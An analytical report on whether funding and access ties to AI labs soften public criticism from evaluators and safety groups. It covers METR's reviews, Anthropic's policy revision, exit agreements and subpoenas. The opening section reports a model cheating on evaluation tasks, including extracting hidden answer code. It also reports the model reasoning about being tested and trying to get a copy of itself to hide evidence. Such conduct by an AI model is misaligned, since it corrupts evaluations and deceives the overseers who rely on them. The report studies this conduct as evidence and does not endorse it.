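METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much framing affects the tone of a technical finding. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the measurement failed. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

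| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehavior.

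A campaigner could have used these facts to criticize OpenAI harshly. METR called them "a reassuring sign" about the company's ability to catch dangerous behavior, because OpenAI had noticed the incidents and shared them. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehavior. This argument is reasonable but also convenient for OpenAI. METR depends on the company for access, and we can't tell from the post alone whether an evaluator that didn't would have chosen the same emphasis.

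Apollo Research also had access to the model before its release. According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned possibly being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. METR also observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. The two evaluators' findings are consistent, but neither is clearly a criticism of OpenAI. The lower figure could mean that the model detects tests less often, or that it detects them without mentioning it in writing. No verdict from an untied group is available for comparison, because the evaluators worked before the public release and METR could read the model's unedited reasoning.

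### What labs could change before publication

Access usually comes with conditions, which METR describes in unusual detail. METR worked from an unredacted draft for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of Anthropic's next Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The last row of the table is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

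| Report | Access | The lab's rights before publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage risk, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| Research automation risk, May 2026 | Non-public supplement, survey questions | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Four-lab pilot, early 2026 | Best internal models, their raw reasoning, company data | Redaction and silent withdrawal, but no approval of the public report | Some supporting details came out |
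| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Model before release, its raw reasoning | Review and approval | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Redaction and veto | Minor wording and clarifications, a better method in one place |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

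Anthropic would have found its veto, seemingly the strongest power in the table, awkward to use, because the company had let METR say publicly throughout both of the early 2026 reviews that they were under way. If no review had then appeared, people would have asked why. METR also delivered its bluntest verdict on an Anthropic document while Anthropic held a veto, so the veto did not prevent plain criticism in that case.

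OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were less clear. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public facts. For that reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Silent withdrawal is harder to detect. Companies in the four-lab pilot could leave at any point before approving the use of their information, and nobody outside would have known. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon isn't in the four-lab report. It may have taken part in a different project, and nothing suggests that it withdrew, but the public record would look the same if a company had withdrawn.

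The pilot report also contains the most direct evidence that depending on labs for access affects what an evaluator publishes. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly good reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

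This counts as muting under the hypothesis, since METR says the tie affected its choices. It's unclear how much criticism the public lost, because a careful evaluator might have dropped weak and irrelevant claims anyway, and METR stands by its conclusions. One of them was that the labs' own AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR could hardly have judged this without access, so the tie that removed some criticism from the report also made the report possible. The greater loss for this inquiry may be that METR avoided comparing companies, because readers can't check whether it was easier on one lab than on another.

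By November 2026 the terms had improved in one respect, because METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep useful information from other AI developers. That is plausible for a study of how quickly a company's research is accelerating, but the redactions mean outsiders largely have to take the conclusions on trust.

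The same access let METR disagree with Anthropic about a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, went further the next day. Anthropic had just written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company will count the threshold as met when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. She was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the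 unredacted assessment. We would expect an employee to make a firmer statement than her employer if METR were protecting its access, but also if an organization were simply more careful than a blogger. The comparison is also inexact because METR was judging the models of July, while Cotra was judging the company in the autumn.

### Anthropic's revision of its safety policy

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had implied that the company would stop training or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It also presented several demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic would not necessarily adopt them alone. The company also promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic argued that pausing while less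 careful rivals continued would not make the world safer.

Everyone could read the same policy, so differences in access matter less here than for METR's reports. Three published responses to it differ in tone.

| Response | Tie to a lab or its investors | Official? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GovAI researchers, by March 17 | Not established | No, the authors' own views | At first "rather negative", then more positive |
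| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI | Not established | Not applicable | Anthropic had largely given up firm commitments, but was honest about it |
| AI Safety Index, July | Tallinn co-founded the institute | Yes, reporting its panel's views | Anthropic should reverse the change |

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund gave the mildest of the three verdicts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and wrote that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They listed six reasons for concern and five for being more positive, yet came out somewhat in favor. A coder would therefore classify the article as critical by counting its arguments, but as mildly supportive by reading only its conclusion.

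They also said they were less alarmed than others because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and because the old policy already had a clause letting it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Someone who had believed the old promise would judge the same change more harshly. This difference in prior belief would show up in S(g), or even look like the effect of a tie, although it has nothing to do with money or access.

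Mowshowitz was more severe, describing Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". But he would also rather Anthropic break its commitments openly than silently, which is close to Williams and Freund's main reason for accepting the change.

The index panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. It called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". Tegmark named no company in that remark, but the index's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments". Google DeepMind received a similar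 recommendation, but the main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta did not include one.

On this issue, an institute with a link to an Anthropic investor was more explicit about Anthropic than about OpenAI. But in the same edition, the panel accused the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of reassuring the public while acting differently, and left Anthropic out. Anthropic may have deserved the omission, since it had supported SB 53 while OpenAI lobbied over SB 1047, but the omission could also reflect favoritism.

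The GovAI article appeared within three weeks of the policy, and the index more than four months after it. This gap is less informative than it seems, because the institute publishes the index twice a year and the delay mostly reflects that schedule. Press releases and short statements would give a better measure of speed, since organizations can issue them whenever they like.

METR helped develop the general idea of tying safeguards to what a model can do, and many labs built their policies on it. Its reviews offer a partial test of Williams and Freund's optimism about Anthropic's new policy, which grew largely because they expected Risk Reports and the list of goals to make Anthropic more transparent. Two months after their article, METR judged the evidence in a central section of the February Risk Report inadequate. Although METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for its evaluations, its public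 judgment weakened one of the better arguments for the new policy.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring would be a useful comparison because it was also a retreat from a structure the company had presented as a safeguard. In May OpenAI abandoned its plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, and in October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. If ties to Anthropic's investors reduce criticism of Anthropic in particular, groups with those ties should have criticized Anthropic's policy change less, relative to OpenAI's restructuring, than groups without them did.

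The responses to the policy change don't complete that comparison, because the index is the only source here that assesses both companies' governance. GovAI's article covers only Anthropic. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, campaigned on OpenAI's governance in 2025 and published a collection of documents called *The OpenAI Files*, but a campaign against one lab can't show how its organizers would have treated another.

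In July 2025, before the restructuring was complete, the index urged OpenAI to keep the strength of its nonprofit governance "to guard against financial pressures". It gave OpenAI a C- for governance and Anthropic an A-. A year later OpenAI had risen to a C and Anthropic had fallen to a B, narrowing the gap from 2.0 points to 1.0. A panel protecting Anthropic would be unlikely to produce that result.

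But the governance grades are a poor measure of what the panel thought of the restructuring. Three experts had joined the panel since the 2025 edition and two had left. The institute had also moved companies' positions on legislation out of the governance area. Of the four indicators that remained in 2026, three concern whistleblowing and only one covers a company's legal structure. OpenAI could have improved its grade by treating whistleblowers better, even if every panelist disliked the restructuring.

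## Direct signs of suppressed criticism

Comparing published assessments of labs misses any criticism that was withheld. Detecting it requires evidence that a person or organization held back. A contract shows exactly what a lab forbade, but not whether the signer had any criticism to make. A first-hand account shows that someone held back, provided the person is candid about the reasons. A lost grant or an organization's closure is only indirect evidence, and it usually has several possible explanations.

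### OpenAI's exit agreements

From at least 2017 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the main terms. Signers had to avoid disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and keep the agreement secret. If they broke it, they were liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered. In later years, employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents suggest that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity provision, despite Altman's denial.

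The post estimates that over 500 people may have signed the agreement. Some of them had moved to organizations that evaluate OpenAI's models, including Apollo Research and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. An organization can therefore refuse all lab money and still employ a head of governance who has signed away the right to criticize one lab. The organization's accounts wouldn't show this tie, and the agreement forbade the employee to mention it. Employment histories don't reliably show who signed, either. Three people first included in the post, among them METR's head of policy, Chris Painter, replied that they had never signed.

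OpenAI backed down within a week of the first press report. On May 23, 2024, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their promise not to disparage it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). One participant in the LessWrong discussions guessed that the exception mainly covered employees who had left to found Anthropic. If so, some of Anthropic's leaders may still be unable to criticize OpenAI freely.

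It was also hard to tell who had been released from the agreement. A former employee from OpenAI's early years got an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and had to ask for permission to say so. The post proposed that everyone who was free of the agreement announce it, so that silence would suggest someone was still bound. The idea came from warrant canaries, which are notices stating that a company has never received a secret government demand for data. The company takes the notice down if it receives one.

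Silence is good evidence that a signer is still bound by the agreement only if most released signers say publicly that they were released. Suppose OpenAI released 400 of 500 signers, and 5% of the 400 said so publicly. Of the 480 who stayed silent, 100 would still be bound. That is 21%, barely more than the 20% among all signers, so silence would be almost no evidence of that. If 90% of the released signers had spoken up, the figure would be 100 out of 140, or 71%. The post counted only five public reports of a release.

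It is harder to tell how much criticism the agreements prevented. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the exit agreements, Fortune (2025) reported. The old terms would probably have stopped him from saying this, but he had since joined Anthropic, and OpenAI's restructuring had given former staff something new to object to. A better test would compare signers with people who left without signing, before and after the release, though it would still suffer from selection bias. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign and later attacked OpenAI over SB 1047, was presumably already more critical than the average signer.

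### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had similar clauses, which became public only after the OpenAI scandal. In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum for a secret promise never to speak badly of the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1. He also said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

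McCandlish also wrote that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. A former employee who left in mid-2022 answered that their agreement had explicitly forbidden disclosure. McCandlish replied that he wasn't denying that confidential agreements had existed. The former employee later reported that Anthropic had released them from the whole agreement, and did not think the company had behaved very badly.

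Anthropic's terms probably silenced fewer people than OpenAI's. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses it loses perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay, not shares they already own. Another employee, who left in mid-2023, said that Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. A startup founder pointed out that standard severance templates contain both clauses, so Anthropic may have adopted them without much thought.

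Still, any silence about Anthropic matters more for this question because of the field's ties to the company. McCandlish's assurance covered safety concerns but left open whether Anthropic would enforce an old agreement against someone who complained about other matters, such as its treatment of staff.

### OpenAI's secret funding of FrontierMath

Unlike the exit agreements, which bound individuals, a contract between OpenAI and Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, limited what a whole organization could say about its tie to a lab. In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that it emerged only afterward that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that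 mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to all of the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. Epoch asked for it before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

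The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admitted that it had not always done so. The lab was therefore responsible for only part of the nondisclosure. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch promised to disclose future sponsors and their access to data from the outset.

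| | OpenAI exit agreements | Anthropic severance terms | FrontierMath contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbade | Disparaging OpenAI; mentioning the agreement | Disparaging Anthropic; in at least one case, mentioning the agreement | Naming OpenAI as the funder without its permission |
| Whom it bound | Departing employees who signed, possibly over 500 | Some departing employees, number unknown | Epoch AI |
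| Cost of refusing | Vested equity, for later leavers | Severance pay | Presumably the commission |
| How it ended | OpenAI released most signers in May 2024 | Anthropic began removing the terms in June 2024 and waived them for safety concerns | OpenAI gave permission in December 2024 |

Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that the contract restricted criticism of OpenAI. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. After the funding became public, Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that he personally believed OpenAI's 25% score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch would have been unlikely to volunteer that caveat if it were protecting OpenAI.

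The case matters more for classifying organizations than for measuring how much they criticize labs. A researcher who classified AI safety groups in early December 2024 would have found no sign that OpenAI was paying for Epoch's best-known project. The secrecy also delayed criticism from others. Only after learning who was paying could observers object that privileged access to the problems would help OpenAI improve its models faster, and that contributors who worried about AI risk might have refused to take part had they known.

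### First-hand accounts

The most informative account of self-censorship is a comment under the LessWrong post on OpenAI's exit agreements. The commenter is almost certainly Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, because the comment describes selling OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and the post lists Barnes as recently released from her agreement. She recalled that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought signing had probably had some effect, mainly because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps her word and can be trusted with confidential information.

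But Barnes also wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, "have felt restricted from honestly sharing their criticisms of labs" with anyone beyond a few trusted people. She gave three main reasons.

- Confidentiality agreements stop people from using anything they saw inside a lab.
- Labs have informal ways to punish critics. They may become "a bit less excited to collaborate on research", enforce secrecy rules more strictly, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.
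- Researchers generally want to be neutral experts and not advocates.

The first two reasons are effects of ties to labs, so a leading evaluator is directly saying that ties reduce public criticism. The third would apply even without ties, although an evaluator may value neutrality partly because labs prefer to work with neutral people. Barnes didn't say how much each reason contributed. Her account also suggests that the exit agreements, which caused the scandal, mattered less than ordinary confidentiality and goodwill, which bad press is unlikely to end. METR later admitted that it left some unflattering claims out of a report on four labs, which fits her description.

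When someone signs a confidentiality agreement to see a lab's internal documents, the public is worse off only if the agreement stops them from saying things they could have worked out from outside, or makes them so unsure of what they may say that they say nothing. If it only stops them from publishing what the documents show, the public is no worse off than if they had never seen the documents.

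In October 2025, when OpenAI was sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticized it, Joshua Achiam, a manager at the company, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great". He began by saying that the remark was possibly a risk to his whole career. The same week, many nonprofit leaders asked a TechCrunch reporter not to name them, to spare their groups from retaliation, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

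Counts of what organizations say in their own names leave out anonymous criticism, so these requests are evidence that such counts are too low. The requests are poor evidence about ties, because Zeff doesn't report how many of these leaders had lab funding or access, and some of them may have been more afraid of the government than of a lab. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had just accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win favorable regulation, and Zeff's article treats the two attacks together.

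### Surveys of private views

A survey could show how common such fears are by asking AI safety staff what they believe about the labs and what they have been willing to say publicly, but no such survey seems to exist. The closest is a 2023 survey in which Jonas Schuett and co-authors compared the views of lab staff, academics and people in civil society. They asked what labs should do to be safe but not whether respondents held anything back, so the results can't distinguish sincere agreement with the labs from caution.

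People might not answer honestly, since admitting to self-censorship could itself annoy a funder. Survey researchers have a method for such questions, called randomized response. Each respondent privately flips a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any one yes means. But if p is the share of people who have withheld a criticism of a lab because of a tie, and y is the share who answer yes, then

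y = ½ + ½p, so p = 2y − 1

If 65% of respondents answer yes, an estimated 30% have held back criticism. Protecting respondents in this way makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. For the difference between 100 people with lab access and 100 who depend only on grants, it would be about 26 points. Even a rough estimate would improve on the present evidence, which comes from a few people who chose to speak.

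### Criticism of the funder

During the argument over Open Philanthropy that led him to post his list of critical grantees, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*) wrote that it was fine and normal for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that it had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did seem happy to work with its critics, but that this was much less true of Good Ventures. His "honest best guess" was that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could strongly affect whether a group got a grant. He thought criticizing Open Philanthropy would also hurt, but much less.

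How much a grantee risks depends on whether it could find the money elsewhere. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that other donors turned down most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended to them. Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, particularly for his own governance and policy team. Habryka offered to bet that the figure was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but conceded that he knew less about Muehlhauser's team and that its share could be substantially lower. Policy groups are the grantees most likely to criticize labs officially, and they may have had more alternatives to Good Ventures than technical researchers did.

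Muehlhauser said he was replying to only a few of Habryka's points, and he did not address the one about criticizing Good Ventures. Habryka is well connected, but his charge remains a guess, because he named no group that had lost a grant for such criticism. If Good Ventures never gave its reasons, the groups themselves might not know why they lost their grants.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that some organizations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies, accepting that a tie can be a problem for a grantee. When another commenter pressed him on politics, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that other donors had money available for this work, and that good projects were scarcer than funds. The main donor's preferences therefore limited what it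 would fund, but the limit he described concerned party politics, not the labs.

A grantee can criticize Anthropic without mentioning Moskovitz, except when the criticism is about the connection between the two, such as the complaint that Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic biases the groups he funds. If Habryka is right, grantees would be especially reluctant to make that complaint. It would then come mostly from people who have no grant to lose or have already lost one, and it would be easy to dismiss them as bitter.

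### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for stricter AI safety laws than the labs wanted, closed in 2025 after its usual donors declined to renew their support. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had publicly warned that it would shut down within 30 days unless it found other money. Outsiders often guess at why a funder refuses a grant, and in this case the center's independence looks at first like the reason.

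Green-Lowe himself gave a different explanation. He agreed with a commenter that one of the center's founders had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had relied far too heavily on this to judge the center's worth. He also thought that AI safety funders lacked formal criteria for evaluating grants and gave too little weight to political experience. A later account attributed the closure to causes including the center's own hiring mistakes, an unreasonably high bar for advocacy projects, and a preference for research over advocacy. Others suspected that hostile press coverage had scared donors away.

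There is little evidence from the funders' side. Green-Lowe complained that they had not explained their methods. One of the reasons he did receive was that a funder had heard from third parties that the center was not a good use of money. One commenter defended the funders' reticence, arguing that they often have private information about a group and good reasons not to publish criticism of it. Muehlhauser had made a similar point months before the closure, writing that a funder's reasons cannot be inferred from a refusal.

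The closure is weak evidence that ties to labs mute criticism. The person with the most reason to accuse the funders of protecting the labs gave other explanations, and a group that closes hasn't softened its criticism to keep a tie. The closure may still have affected surviving groups, because a director who saw one of the few organizations lobbying Congress full-time run out of money could conclude that advocacy is risky, whatever the donors' reasons were. Holly Elmore's complaint about Coefficient Giving's refusal to fund PauseAI US is just as hard to assess, because an outsider who doesn't know the funder's reasons can't tell whether it refused over criticism or quality.

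### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Labs can also put pressure on groups that have no ties to them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defense against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring, and suggested that Musk might be behind the critics.

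OpenAI's demands covered much more than Musk. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, reports that OpenAI asked The Midas Project for the names of all its donors, with dates and amounts, and for every document about OpenAI's governance, which would have included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI asked Encode for all communications about SB 53, which Encode had sponsored. OpenAI also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its documents on SB 1047.

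Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and Kwon said the other groups' opposition raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He also said that serving papers through a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure, The Decoder reported. A company can reasonably ask whether a rival is paying its opponents, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about a state bill to find out. In August, a judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering, given the scope of what OpenAI was seeking.

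The costs fell on very small organizations. The Midas Project had one employee, Tyler Johnston, and had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but when he tried to buy legal insurance afterward, every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. Encode, which had three employees, found lawyers who worked for free. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A large group with a rich funder could have paid such bills easily. A grant from someone like Moskovitz might therefore make a group freer to criticize OpenAI, even if it made the group more careful about Anthropic.

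Such pressure could narrow or widen the gap between tied and untied groups. Suppose tied groups publish an average of four criticisms of OpenAI a year and untied groups publish ten. If subpoenas frighten the untied groups into publishing only seven, the gap falls from six to three, and ties appear to matter half as much even though the tied groups haven't changed. If the subpoenas instead anger the untied groups into publishing fourteen, the gap grows to ten, and ties appear to matter more.

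The public record shows more anger than fear. Calvin's account of his subpoena spread widely on X, and Johnston challenged Kwon there by name, pointing out that he himself had once said Musk's xAI made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", as Futurism reports. Fear would be less visible, because a group that decided not to criticize OpenAI after seeing what happened to The Midas Project would have had no reason to announce it. The fear may also have spread to groups hoping for money from the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about the foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company.

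Even the angry responses to the subpoenas may have displaced other criticism. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which also received a subpoena, called the affair "a bit of a distraction technique" because reporters were writing about the subpoenas when the larger issue was who would control OpenAI's charitable assets. Nonprofits' protests about their treatment would raise a count of critical statements about OpenAI that autumn, even if the same groups were publishing less about the restructuring. Researchers would need to code the subject of each statement to detect that decline.

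## Whether strategy and selection explain the differences

Selection and strategy would probably make tied groups criticize frontier labs less than untied groups do, even if the ties never changed what anyone wrote. To measure the effect of the ties, researchers need to know what each group was like before it had ties.

### Groups that chose to work with labs

Apollo Research published its strategy before its first known grant from a funder with links to a lab. In its launch announcement of May 29, 2023, it wrote that "we want to work with AGI labs" to reduce the chance that they release deceptive models (Apollo Research, 2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) It hoped to become an outside auditor and was already looking for ways to protect the labs' trade secrets during audits. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup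 Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June. An auditor that needs labs to invite it in has a reason to keep its public criticism measured, whoever funds it.

The order of events isn't conclusive, though, because the prospect of a tie can influence a group before the tie exists. In the announcement, Apollo also asked for money and said it could make good use of another $4 million to $6 million. Founders who know which foundations pay for this kind of work may describe a strategy those foundations will like.

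Apollo now generally charges the organizations it evaluates a market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the results, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. METR does similar work but takes no money from labs, and it now also rules out donations from any frontier lab's employees. Comparing Apollo with METR would reveal more about the effect of payment than comparing either with PauseAI US, because Apollo and METR both need the labs' trust to do their work.

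Other groups choose to stay out of politics. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a small benchmark project for Anthropic in 2024 and model evaluations for xAI in 2025. Epoch also says it takes no position on AI policy and does not lobby. That neutrality would keep it off legislators' lists of supporters even if it had no lab clients, although it presumably also helps Epoch attract those clients.

Some groups prefer to apply pressure in private. *The invisible side of AI governance*, an insider's account of the French safety center CeSIA, estimates that 70% of the center's work is invisible to the public, mostly memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker. A count of public statements would miss nearly all of this work. The account also grants that people outside institutions are freer to say what they believe, so groups that work this way give up some candor. Transformer's *Will AI safety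 become a mass movement?* credits insiders with helping to put testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act and counts Britain's AI Security Institute among the insider strategy's successes, though it calls such gains fragile.

Members of a group with ties to a lab may also sincerely think well of it. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to a long critique of the company that they strongly disagreed with it, and that if they had agreed, they would have quit and spoken out years ago. Even a lab's own employee, then, may not be withholding criticism.

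### Critics who refuse or give up ties

AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, has refused corporate donations since 2022. Its policy, which Longterm Wiki quotes, rules out money from "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". Since AI Now refused the money in order to hold companies to account, its lack of corporate funding can hardly be the original cause of its criticism.

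Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he thought owning shares might bias his thinking and public statements in the company's favor. This is an example of selection, because a likely critic avoided a financial tie. But he avoided it partly because he thought it might affect what he said, so his decision also lends some support to the muting hypothesis.

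Criticism can also end a tie. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after opponents of SB 1047 used it to accuse him of a conflict of interest, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. He was already campaigning for the bill when he gave the equity away, so someone who recorded his finances only after the bill's defeat might wrongly conclude that he could campaign for it because he had no such stake. He was also a safety adviser to xAI, whose owner backed the bill.

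### How selection alone produces a gap

Suppose there are two kinds of safety group. When a lab does something open to criticism, such as weakening a safety promise, cooperative groups criticize it publicly 30% of the time and confrontational groups 80% of the time. Ties have no effect on either kind. But labs and funders prefer cooperative groups, so 80% of tied groups are cooperative, compared with 30% of untied groups. The average rates of criticism are then

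tied groups: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%

untied groups: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 80% = 65%

Tied groups criticize labs 25 percentage points less often than groups without ties, although no group has softened its criticism. The gap arises because tied groups are more likely to have a cooperative strategy. A researcher can check for this by comparing groups that have the same strategy, which statisticians call adjusting for strategy. Cooperative groups criticize labs 30% of the time and confrontational groups 80%, with or without ties, so the gap disappears within each strategy.

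Adjusting for strategy would also eliminate the gap if muting had caused all of it. Suppose that before they had ties, only 30% of the tied groups were cooperative, the same share as among untied groups, and that they criticized labs 65% of the time. Half of all the tied groups then gave up confrontation to win a grant or keep their access to models, which raised the cooperative share to 80% and cut their rate of criticism to 40%. The ties would then have caused the whole 25-point gap, but data collected afterward would show exactly the same figures as before, and adjusting for strategy would again reduce the gap to zero.

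When a group's strategy came before its tie, strategy is a confounder, meaning something that affects both who has ties and who criticizes. Researchers should adjust for it. When the tie produced the strategy, strategy is a mediator, a step through which the tie has its effect, and adjusting for it hides the muting that researchers are looking for. In this example, if c is the share of tied groups that were cooperative before their first tie, then

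muting = (0.80 − c) × 50 percentage points

where 50 is the difference between the two kinds of group's rates of criticism.

| Cooperative before the first tie (c) | Gap due to muting | Gap due to selection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 points | 25 points |
| 55% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 30% | 25 points | 0 points |

Calculating c requires dated documents such as Apollo's announcement, because a group's current website isn't enough. Even dated documents may reflect a tie the founders hoped to form.

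A researcher who adjusts for how much each group trusts the lab may also remove part of the tie's effect on criticism, because staff who work with a lab for years may come to trust it, perhaps with good reason.

If ties to labs change a group's strategy, adjusting for strategy can even make ties seem to encourage criticism. Tied groups that stay confrontational are probably the boldest of the confrontational groups, since the other tied groups stopped being confrontational. If they criticize labs 90% of the time and confrontational groups without ties do so 80% of the time, tied groups would look more critical in a comparison of confrontational groups alone.

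### Selection and the field as a whole

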